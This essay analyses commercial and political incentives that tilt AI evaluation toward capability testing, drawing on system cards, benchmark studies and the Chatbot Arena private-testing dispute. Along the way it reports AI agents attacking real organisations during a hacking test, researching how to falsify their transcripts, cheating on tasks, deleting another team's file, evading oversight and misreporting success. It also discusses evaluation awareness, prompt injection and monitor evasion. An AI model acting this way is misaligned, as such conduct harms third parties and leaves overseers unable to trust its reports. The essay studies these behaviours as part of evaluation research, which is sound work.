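# Commercial and political incentives that tilt AI evaluation toward capability testing

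## What capability tests, propensity tests and impact studies measure

AI evaluation tests how well AI models perform, how they behave and how they affect people. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google evaluate their own models as first-party evaluators. Third-party evaluators are universities, charities, specialist companies and a few government bodies, mainly the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI (since 2026 CAISSI), the testing centre at the US standards agency NIST. Many evaluations use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that results can be compared across models and over time. Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing their tests and safeguards.

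Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that users and policymakers mostly rely on published evaluation results instead of running tests themselves, and that the EU's AI Act uses benchmarks to identify models that pose systemic risks. Critics say developers and governments test heavily for what a model can do, because high scores sell products and show who is ahead. They say the same organizations test too little for how a model tends to behave or how it affects society, because those findings embarrass them. Judging this criticism requires separating these three subjects, which is hard because a single test run can produce findings on more than one of them.

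### One coding agent, three questions

A coding agent is an AI model that can write, run and change software with little supervision. Researchers can ask whether it can break into a server, how often it cheats on a task it could do honestly, and how software security changes once many firms use it.

Capability evaluations test what a model can do, such as break into a server, when the tester helps or pushes it to do its best. AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI later reported that a newer version finished in 6 of 10. That network had no active defences. Zero Energy, a harder range,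 has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. This is a form of elicitation, which means bringing out a model's best performance by supplying tools, improving the instructions, allowing more time or removing filters. Without elicitation, a tester can conclude little from a model's failure, because a more skilful user might succeed. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine hacking test run under similar conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In July 2026 the institute discovered that the agents in that test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations,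 so a test meant to measure capability also gave some evidence of the agents' propensities.

Propensity evaluation measures how often a model behaves in a given way when it is free to do otherwise. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI used its existing hacking tests, each of which hides a string of letters and numbers in a simulated environment and sets rules on how a model may look for it. AISI counted any action that broke the rules or fell outside the task's scope as cheating, and had a language model check the full record of each attempt for such actions. Every model sometimes tried to cheat. The rates did not clearly rise or fall with capability, so a ranking by hacking skill would have been a poor guide to which models cheated most. AISI thinks much of the difference in rates between models comes from how each developer trains them. The figures are a lower bound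 because the model checking the records may have missed cases.

Cheating also inflates capability scores, as CAISI found when it searched its own logs. In CVE-Bench, an agent has to exploit a known software flaw and prove it by, for example, making a server unresponsive. GPT-4o ignored the flaw and kept sending the server random data until it stopped responding. The automatic scorer passed it, even though the model had not shown the skill being tested.

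Some testers build scenarios specifically for this behaviour. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one security company's tests, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs on ordinary tasks and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Such a rate can change with the agent's situation, so it is not a fixed trait. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) covers 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When the shared record of teammates' work was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted.

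Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is another reason to doubt test results. The non-profit evaluator METR investigated a July 2026 incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company, during a hacking benchmark. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents researched ways to falsify their own transcripts because they mistakenly believed the scorer would check whether they had solved the task as intended. An agent that reasons about its scorer in this way might also behave better in tests than in ordinary use.

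Measuring the agent's effect on software security requires a societal impact evaluation, which studies a model's effects on people, groups, institutions or the environment, or the model properties that produce those effects. Tests of the agent alone cannot determine this effect, because it would also depend on how carefully staff review the agent's work and whether attackers have the same agent. A researcher would have to compare, for instance, exploitable flaws in the code of firms that adopted the agent with those at similar firms that did not.

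Records of actual use give some evidence of impact. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading oversight and of misrepresenting success, each in around 2% of sessions. Some agents merged changes into a project's main code without authorisation. The study measures propensity in real use, but not how much damage followed. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gives more direct evidence of damage, with 3,607 incidents that users reported publicly, 121 of them rated as irreversible or critical. But these reports are unverified, and they don't provide a rate because the total number of uses is unknown.

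"Social impact" can also have a narrower meaning. Reuel and colleagues separate base-level evaluations of the model's own properties from people- and society-level evaluations of consequences such as inequality or lost trust. They count only the base-level evaluations, which cover bias, sensitive content, uneven performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A developer could score perfectly in all seven categories without providing any information about software security.

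### Telling an ability from a tendency

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them more precisely. It treats both as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass, which is a fact about what would happen if someone struck it. The tester estimates $p(v \mid \pi, \theta)$, the probability of a behaviour $v$ given features $\pi$ of the situation and properties $\theta$ of the system. The disposition is a capability if this probability changes with the difficulty of the behaviour, and a propensity if it changes with the incentives, such as signs that someone is watching or a prompt that makes the act look justified. For the coding agent, a tester could measure capability by gradually hardening the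 server and noting where the break-ins stop, then measure propensity by holding the task's difficulty fixed and varying what the agent stands to gain by cheating.

Few evaluations do this. Voudouris and colleagues compare the usual average score to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea by dipping in eight makeshift indicators, including a piece of chocolate and a hand, and reporting 62.5% because five of them responded. The same objection applies to an average over 25 cheating scenarios, though it can still show that one model cheats far more than another on those scenarios.

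*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) models propensities differently from capabilities. In a standard model of capability, the chance of success is $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the task, $a$ is the sharpness of the transition and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so more ability always helps. For propensities, the paper multiplies two such curves, $\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$, leaving aside a scaling factor, so success is likely only when the tendency $\theta$ lies between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. Suppose a system must choose between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The middle option has the highest expected value, at 15 dollars, but a system that is too cautious takes the certain 10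 dollars and one that is too willing to take risks gambles on the 500. Most people would agree that less cheating is better, but they disagree about the right amount of caution or willingness to refuse a request, so scores for those propensities are harder to turn into a ranking.

Ability can also affect measures of tendency. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, a 2024 working document, gives the example of truthfulness: a model that learns more facts will make more true statements even if it has become no more honest. Similarly, a more capable agent has less need of shortcuts, so it may cheat less often even if it is just as inclined to cheat.

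### Persuasion, hijacking and other awkward cases

Persuasion studies can fall under all three headings, so they are best classified by what they measured rather than by their titles. Testers measure a capability when they ask a model to change people's minds and help it do its best, and *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* lists persuasion, like hacking, as a dangerous capability. They measure a propensity when they count how often the model manipulates users who wanted only information. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues observe that a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion, so a poor result may reflect either weak skills or a low propensity. An impact study would examine whether public opinion shifts when millions of people consult the model. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's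 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers always to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, and to consider propensities as well as capabilities when they identify the sources of risk.

Hijacking is harder to classify. An agent that reads web pages or documents may come across instructions that an attacker has hidden in them, and if it obeys, the attacker controls it. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, calls this attack indirect prompt injection. The agent may be unable to tell its owner's instructions from a stranger's, or it may be too ready to comply. On the test that Voudouris and colleagues propose, the weakness is one of capability if hijackings increase as attackers disguise their instructions better, and one of propensity if they increase as the planted text claims more authority while the disguise stays the same. A real attacker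 would vary both. Hijacking tests seem to fit better under propensity, because they typically count how often the agent goes along with the attack, and nobody coaches the agent to resist. However, an agent that can't spot the attack can hardly choose to resist it.

Sources differ on how to classify bias. The EU code lists discriminatory bias among a model's propensities, according to the law firm BCLP, whereas Reuel and colleagues count it as social impact. Any tally of evaluations by type therefore depends on classification choices like these.

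### The argument and the meaning of "tilt"

The critics' complaint can now take the form of an argument with four premises:

1. Evaluation leans toward capability.
2. Developers and governments gain from capability results, which sell products, show who is ahead and fit the mandates of security agencies.
3. Developers and governments lose from findings on propensity and societal impact, which embarrass them or expose them to legal and political trouble.
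4. These gains and losses, rather than considered reasons, explain the lean.

Premises 1 to 3 can all be true while premise 4 is false. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation has a motive to recommend surgery, but the patient may still need it. Similarly, a developer might profit from capability scores and fear the findings of other evaluations, yet test mainly for capability for a good reason, such as learning whether a model could do catastrophic damage before asking whether it would. A lack of methods is another possible cause. Reuel and colleagues attribute the sparse reporting on privacy and on data workers to a lack of reliable ways to measure them, which would explain it without any motive. But reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after developers had shown that they could do it, which looks more like a choice.

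A lean is therefore not a fault in itself. Tilt is the unjustified part of a lean, the amount by which capability's share exceeds what it would get under considered priorities. Considered priorities are the allocation an evaluator would choose based on the expected value of the information, ignoring what it stands to gain or lose from the results. Capability could have an 80% share with no tilt, or a 50% share with a lot of it. Nobody can observe the share that considered priorities would give capability, and informed people disagree about it. Habit could also produce a tilt, so even a proven tilt would not show that commercial or political pressure was involved.

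Capability testing's share of evaluation also depends on what is counted, which could be money and staff, published results, or weight in decisions to release a model. These shares can differ. A developer might assign 40% of its testing staff to capability, give capability 80% of the results in its system card, and release any model that stays under a capability threshold, however it behaves, which gives capability 100% of the weight in the decision. If considered priorities called for 50% in each case, capability would be getting 10 percentage points too little of the staff, 30 too much of the published results and 50 too much of the weight in the decision. Selective disclosure, which means publishing favourable results and withholding unfavourable ones or never producing them, could cause such a gap between the work and the published results. Outsiders can count published results, but they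 seldom see staffing figures and can only partly reconstruct release decisions from safety policies and system cards.

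## How far published evaluation leans toward capability

The first of the four premises, that evaluation leans toward capability, should be the easiest to check, because anyone can read what developers publish. A direct test would sort every evaluation in a large set of releases into capability, propensity and societal impact, then compare the totals. Two large studies come close. Reuel and colleagues score how much developers report about social impact but do not count capability tests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study of system cards, counts evaluations of every kind but sorts them by who ran them. The remaining evidence has to come from individual system cards.

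### What developers report about social impact

Reuel and colleagues gathered 186 reports that developers published alongside new models, including system cards, technical reports and press releases, and 248 sources that appeared after release. Of the 248, third parties alone produced 211, developers alone produced 17, and the other 20 were by developers that had tested other companies' models as well as their own. Annotators scored the sources from 0 to 3 for how much detail they gave on the seven base-level dimensions, such as bias and environmental impact.

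A developer that wrote nothing specific about a dimension scored 0, and one that wrote only that it checks for bias scored 1. A benchmark result with little explanation of the method scored 2. The top score required enough detail for a reader to understand the test and put the result in context. The rules were more lenient for environmental and financial costs, where naming the chips and the running time was enough for a 1 because a reader could estimate the cost from them. Pairs of annotators independently scored 390 items and agreed exactly on 85%, which suggests that different readers apply the scale similarly.

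Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. The developers' average seems to include results published after release, because the quarterly scores for the 186 release reports average only about 0.56. Sensitive content, such as hate speech, was the best-covered dimension, yet half of these reports had nothing specific on it. 67% had nothing specific on bias, 83% on privacy, and 92% on the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Google averaged 1.30, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51, while all three xAI releases scored 0 on every dimension.

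The comparison is biased in favor of third parties because the researchers selected the two kinds of document differently. They found outside papers by searching for terms such as "stereotype" or "carbon", so a paper usually entered the sample because it studied the dimension in question. They included release reports regardless of content and gave them a zero for every dimension they skipped. Excluding those zeros raises the developers' average at release to about 1.7, which closes roughly half of the gap. Part of the remaining gap may reflect the kind of document, since the searches for outside papers kept only peer-reviewed work, and reviewers expect authors to explain their methods, an expectation that doesn't apply to press releases.

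Reuel and colleagues also ran a regression that allows for differences between developers, countries and years. In six of the seven dimensions, a developer's odds of getting a higher score were about 9 to 106 times lower than a third party's. But the regression uses the same sample, so it can't correct for how the sources were selected. The estimate for the seventh dimension, data and moderation labour, is too uncertain to show a difference in either direction because the sample contains no third-party results on it.

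That last gap matters more than the averages suggest, because outsiders usually can't fill it. They can test a released model for bias or hate speech, and about half of the third-party results in the sample concern sensitive content. But they can't measure the electricity a developer used in training, or find out what it paid its data workers, unless the developer tells them.

A zero can mean that the developer ran no test or that it ran one and didn't publish the result, and a reader of the report can't tell which. The annotators had a rule for developers that openly stated they had skipped an evaluation, but they never needed it.

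### The fall since 2022

The yearly averages below combine the quarterly scores that Reuel and colleagues publish for release reports, weighting each quarter by the number of models released in it.

| Dimension | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | January to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Sensitive content | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Uneven performance across groups | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
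| Environmental impact | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Privacy | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Financial cost | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| All seven | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Number of models | 17 | 38 | 74 | 47 |

Environmental reporting fell the most, mainly between 2022 and 2023. Its score recovered slightly in 2024, then fell again. Bias reporting declined more slowly, and privacy reporting could not fall much because its score was already low.

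Some of this could come from a change in who was releasing models. The 2022 column covers 17 releases, so a few conscientious developers could have raised its figures. But the same pattern appears within single companies. Meta described its bias evaluations in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. Google and Anthropic show similar declines.

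In the third quarter of 2025, the last in the data, the overall average rose to 0.66 from 0.28 the quarter before, reaching its highest level since early 2024. Bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09 and privacy from 0 to 0.64. Environmental reporting fell further, to 0.18, and data and moderation labour stayed at zero. The quarter contains only 11 releases, and four fully detailed reports would be enough to produce its entire bias score, so the rise is weak evidence of a recovery.

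Developers also publish some results late. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing the model, and Google and Mistral published environmental figures for Gemini 2.0 and Mistral's Large model between six months and a year and a half after release. These later reports tend to be more thorough than launch reports, but many customers have already chosen a model by then.

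These findings are good evidence that developers publish little about the social impact of their models, and mostly less than they used to, but they don't show on their own that evaluation leans toward capability. The study doesn't score capability reporting, so a company that published almost nothing would score as badly as one that published a hundred benchmark results and nothing on bias. Reuel and colleagues describe general capability evaluations as widespread, which is surely right, but they treat this as background and don't measure it.

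The study also omits much of what this debate is about. It scores whether developers reported a test, not whether the test was good. It leaves out joint evaluations with AISI, METR and the research group Apollo Research because their subjects, such as biosecurity, fall outside the seven dimensions, as do cheating and deception by agents. The restriction to base-level properties matters less, because developers could hardly have measured later effects on society before release.

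### 519 evaluations in 75 system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards, including capability tests, to the organization behind it. Of the 519 evaluations it found, 68% (about 353) were internal, meaning that developers ran them on their own models. Developers therefore chose most of what a reader of system cards learns. A company that wanted to favour capability would have had the opportunity, but the figure doesn't show whether any company did so, because an internal test can measure whether a model cheats as easily as whether it can hack.

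The cards average about seven evaluations each. OpenAI's recent cards list several times as many tests under separate headings, so either many of the 75 cards are short or the study groups related tests together. Grouping would also affect a count by type. Ten hacking exercises could count as ten capability evaluations or as one, which would change capability's share of the total.

### Sorting the tests in one card

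The count below sorts the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) by what they measure. It covers the chapters from page 7 to page 70, which deal with safety, robustness, health, factual errors, alignment and monitoring. Each lowest-level heading that names a test counts once, however many tasks the test contains. Headings that only break down or discuss a test's results don't count, and neither does a section on training. Tests of the best the model can do count as capability, tests of how it tends to behave count as propensity, and tests of bias, privacy, energy use or effects on people count as societal impact.

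In its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that it runs safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings, where the model reasons least before answering, because that reflects most actual use. It runs capability tests at maximum effort to find the upper limit. This matches the distinction between what a model tends to do and what it can do. It also leaves a gap in safety testing, because a model's behavior in quick chats may not predict how it behaves as an agent working at full effort for hours.

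By this rule the chapters contain 27 tests, and 22 of them measure propensity:

- Four examine how the model handles harmful requests, including requests from users under 18.
- Three examine how it responds to attacks: two sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, and one set of prompt injections.
- One puts it in simulated conversations about mental health, and one looks at factual errors in cases that users had flagged.
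- Thirteen concern alignment. They include whether an agent respects warnings, whether it exploits a planted opportunity during a difficult hacking problem, whether it deceives a user when its search tool breaks, and whether it gets drawn into messages from other agents. AISI and Apollo Research each ran one of the thirteen.

Only three of the tests measure capability. HealthBench tests how well the model answers health questions, and the other two test how well it can control what it writes in its reasoning and how well it can evade a monitor. Two more tests measure how easily a monitor can spot misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning, which is neither an ability nor a tendency in the usual sense. None of the 27 headings mentions bias, privacy, energy use or labour.

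This count excludes a separate chapter of capability tests, which starts on page 71 and covers what OpenAI calls preparedness. If that chapter has 19 tests, which is quite possible, capability tests would equal propensity tests in number. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, divides its capability tests into seven groups covering biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). If the September chapter is organized similarly, about three tests in each group would make the two kinds roughly equal, but a strong lean toward capability would require far more.

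The totals depend on how the tests are classified. Reuel and colleagues would probably put the four tests of harmful requests under sensitive content, which would leave four tests under societal impact and 18 under propensity. Jailbreaks could also be counted as capability tests, since an attacker is pushing the model as hard as possible. Neither change would make capability dominant in these chapters or add a test of energy use or working conditions.

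### Anthropic's cards and the growth of propensity testing

Anthropic's recent cards have a similar mixture. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 opens with the model's abilities in biology and chemistry, AI research and hacking. It then covers how the model handles harmful requests, child safety, mental health, elections and political even-handedness, so it includes at least some material on bias. One section contains two kinds of test. Anthropic measured how well a version of the model with reduced safety training could run a covert influence campaign, which is a test of capability. It also measured how often the ordinary model refused malicious requests, and reports that Opus 5.5 had the lowest refusal rate of the models compared.

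The order of chapters in a system card is a poor guide to emphasis. Mowshowitz, who covers most major system cards, lists the sections of two companies' November cards in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Both companies' cards begin with the dangers of what the model can do. OpenAI moved its preparedness chapter from tenth in September to second in November.

Long accounts of model behaviour were already appearing in 2025. According to Anthropic's summary, the November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes an alignment assessment that covered sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the ability to sabotage work, and evaluation awareness. OpenAI has since widened its own range. Its August 2026 update was the first to include dedicated tests of behaviour toward users under 18, and the GPT-6 Astra card also includes them. So while developers were writing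 less about energy use, at least one was publishing detailed findings on how its models behave. In the leading companies' cards, the neglect falls mainly on societal impact, a difference critics miss when they group societal impact and propensity together as the neglected kinds of evaluation.

Counting headings ignores differences in the size of tests. One of the 22 propensity tests in the GPT-6 Astra card is a simulation built from OpenAI's own coding work, which OpenAI says used more than 54,000 tasks. That one test may have cost more than several short benchmarks. None of these sources gives staff numbers or budgets by type of test, so the premise that evaluation leans toward capability remains untested for money and effort.

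Readers may also learn less from a long section on behaviour than its length suggests. In its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness using tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this influence a real choice, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far good audit results would carry over to ordinary use. Capability scores have a comparable weakness when models cheat, but testers can at least check whether the model solved the task.

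### Launch announcements and decisions about safeguards

Developers' customer announcements lean much further toward capability than their system cards do. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has five sections on what the models can do, covering everyday work, professional documents, computer use, coding and cybersecurity, followed by one on safety and alignment. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) has four on performance, coding, cybersecurity and science, then one on safety and alignment and one on data privacy. An advertisement shouldn't be expected to be as balanced as a safety document, but a customer who reads only the announcement will see mostly capability evaluations, even where they don't make up most of the full record.

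Capability also seems to carry more weight in decisions about safeguards. Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 separates the ability to help make known chemical and biological weapons from the ability to help make new ones. Anthropic judged that the model had only the first, and chose its biological safeguards accordingly. OpenAI's November card labels groups of tests by the capability level they help to assess, "High" or "Critical". Both developers described in advance a level of ability that matters, then tested whether the model had reached it.

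Findings about behaviour can also change an official judgement. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. It still released the model, which may have been reasonable, since a low risk can be worth taking. But unlike with a capability threshold, outsiders can't tell from this kind of rating how much cheating or deception would have been enough to delay the release.

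## Capability scores as advertising

Launch announcements from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers give most of their space to capability, which fits the second premise, that capability results help companies sell their models. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) listed the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers cited when announcing 139 model releases in 2025. Most of the popular ones test maths, general knowledge or coding, and tests of agents' skills became more common during the year. The researchers classified none of the 231 as addressing bias, potential harms or safety problems such as prompt injection.

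That zero is debatable, because one of the popular benchmarks, SimpleQA, arguably measures a tendency in part. It tests whether a model answers short factual questions correctly, and the result depends partly on whether the model guesses when it doesn't know. The study also leaves out system cards, where developers usually put their bias and safety results. But premise 2 is about what developers think will attract customers, so announcements are the right documents to count.

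### How a score becomes an advertisement

A capability test can involve thousands of attempts at hundreds of tasks, but its result is a single number that fits in a headline. Readers don't need to know what the tasks were, so a developer can use the number to promote whatever it wants to sell. Its creators describe LiveCodeBench as a coding benchmark, but only 53.7% of the announcements that cited it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have listed it under reasoning, and xAI once put it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Known errors don't seem to stop developers from citing a benchmark either. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. According to Baack and colleagues, more than 60% of that year's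 mentions of the benchmark came after the report.

Scores also let people rank competing models. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. Few buyers could say what a model scoring 57 can do that one scoring 55 can't, but anyone can understand that Kimi K3 came third. Such rankings can look more certain than the tests justify. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) gave leading models about 100 small everyday tasks each day in the second half of August 2026, and the top three models frequently swapped places.

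Investors appear to treat a high ranking as news about the product. Before Kimi K3, the Chinese company Zhipu had the index's highest-scoring open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports that Zhipu's shares fell 35.1% between 15 and 17 July, and those of its rival MiniMax fell 17.1%. Companies were also reporting earnings that week, chip stocks were falling and the war between the US and Iran was escalating. Taboga doesn't try to separate these causes, so it's unclear how much of the fall came from Kimi K3. Investors also looked beyond the score. Alibaba and Tencent, which make competing models but have other large businesses, fell only 0.7% and 1.3%. When DeepSeek's R1 model shook the markets in January 2025, the main reason was its reportedly low training cost.

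Evidence about customers is less direct. When they launch a model, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their positions on Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). They presumably expect customers to care. None of these studies measures how many sales a higher score brings, and a good score may be a poor guide to how well a model does the work a customer needs. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 included its performance on the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions.

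The developer also chooses which scores to show. Of the 231 benchmarks that Baack and colleagues counted, 146 appeared in the announcements of only one developer. Developers had wholly or partly built 36 of them and used them to test their own models. Anthropic, for example, created the biology benchmark BioMysteryBench and highlighted the result when it launched Claude Fable 5. A company can have good reasons to write its own test, since public ones soon become too easy. But it can also see its model's score before deciding whether to disclose the test.

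Developers sometimes influence the scores they advertise in less visible ways. OpenAI promoted its o3 model in late 2024 with a score on FrontierMath, a very difficult maths benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's creation, had agreed with its makers to keep its funding secret until the o3 release, and had promised only verbally not to train the model on it. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has said that the company's Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit", because the team used different models for different benchmarks.

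It is harder to show that such practices are widespread. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates models' ability twice, once from nine benchmarks on which leading developers had published scores and once from ten on which they had not. If developers were training for the tests they publish, or publishing only their good results, models should look better on the first set. They did, but only by the equivalent of two or three months of normal progress, and chance could easily explain the difference. With only 19 benchmarks, the comparison could miss a moderate effect. It also can't explain why developers advertise capability scores and hardly any others, because every score in the comparison measures capability.

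### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, is the best-documented case of choosing a score. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed AI models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each AI model's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. People treat the result as a ranking of ability, although an answer can win votes for its friendly tone as well as for being correct.

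*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models. It found that some developers could enter several unreleased versions under code names and then publish the score of only one. For January to March 2025, it identified 10 private versions from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. According to the paper's conference abstract, the developer with 27 private versions then made one model public, in second place. The software developer Simon Willison notes that the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was not the one Meta released.

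Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if every version is equally good, because each score is an estimate that includes some luck. If $\hat\beta_k$ is the estimated score of version $k$, then with two or more versions

$$E[\max_k \hat\beta_k] > E[\hat\beta_k],$$

so the best of several scores is on average higher than any one of them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a smaller developer that competes on the leaderboard, and they tried this on the real site. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The margin of error was about 20 points on each score, so the gap is no surprise, but a developer that can discard the lower score keeps the lucky one. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, the best of 10 identical copies would score about 16 points too high on average, and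 the best of 27 about 20. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Singh and colleagues also simulated the practice, with less convincing results. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. The two figures can't both come from the same simulation, because testing more versions can't lower the expected best score.

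Arena replied that the size of the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary, not on anything measured on the site. It estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that in 2025 it had tested nine for Cohere, more than for OpenAI or xAI. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, Arena planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

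The two sides are partly measuring different things. Arena's 11 points are the part due to luck, which new votes remove. A version that Arena's users actually prefer keeps its advantage. Arena regards this as a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the answers that win votes also serve customers well. If they don't, a company with 27 entries has 27 chances to find the version that best suits the leaderboard. New votes also don't help when the company sells a different model from the one that was ranked.

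Some evidence suggests that models can be fitted to Arena. Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model on varying amounts of Arena data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena reasonably objects that ArenaHard has a fixed set of 500 questions and uses a language model as judge, so the gain might not appear in human votes. Still, the developers with the most models on the site also collect the most data from it, and Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the total.

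Since that dispute, Arena has become a large business. It incorporated in April 2025 and began selling detailed evaluations that September. By June 2026 its annualized revenue had reached $100 million, up from $30 million in December. Roof and Drew report in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft. Arena therefore ranks companies that pay it. The revenue also supports premise 2, since developers are paying to learn how their models do with Arena's users, though they are also paying for help improving the models.

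### Alarming results as publicity

Good scores on exams and coding tasks are obvious advertising. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that frightening results can also work as advertising. He wrote the essay around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, when few rules made a model's release depend on its test results, but his argument doesn't depend on the law of the time.

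Journalists, company founders and people on social media respond to news that a model can do something new and scary, so evaluators who want an audience have a reason to run the tests most likely to produce it. Greater precision attracts little extra attention. Leicht thinks the public distinguishes at best between a model that could do something, one that can and one that will, with thresholds at roughly 0%, 10% and 90%. A result of 1% therefore makes almost as good a headline as 50%.

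Developers benefit from findings that their models are dangerous, because those findings imply that the models are capable. A model that could help attack a power station must be very good with software. Similarly, a company that says it is close to human-level AI gains credibility when an outside tester finds that its model can scheme. Developers also decide which testers get early access and which findings appear prominently in the system card, so they can encourage the results that suit them.

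For hacking, the 1% headline has some justification because an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds in 1% of independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. For propensity, however, the rate is usually the whole finding. A company might give real work to an agent that cheats on one task in a hundred, but not to one that cheats on half of them. If both results produce the same headline, measuring rates carefully brings an evaluator little attention. Even independent evaluators that sell no models therefore have a reason to prefer dramatic capability tests.

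Leicht's argument is plausible, but he supports it with examples and doesn't measure headlines, funding or sales. It also separates capability from propensity less cleanly than it seems to. He treats scheming as a capability finding, but it alarms people partly because a model might scheme unprompted, which is a question of propensity. Frightening stories about what a model did can spread as fast as stories about what it can do, but they affect the company differently. Saying that a model can break into a bank suggests a powerful product, while saying that it broke into one when asked to tidy a spreadsheet suggests a defective one.

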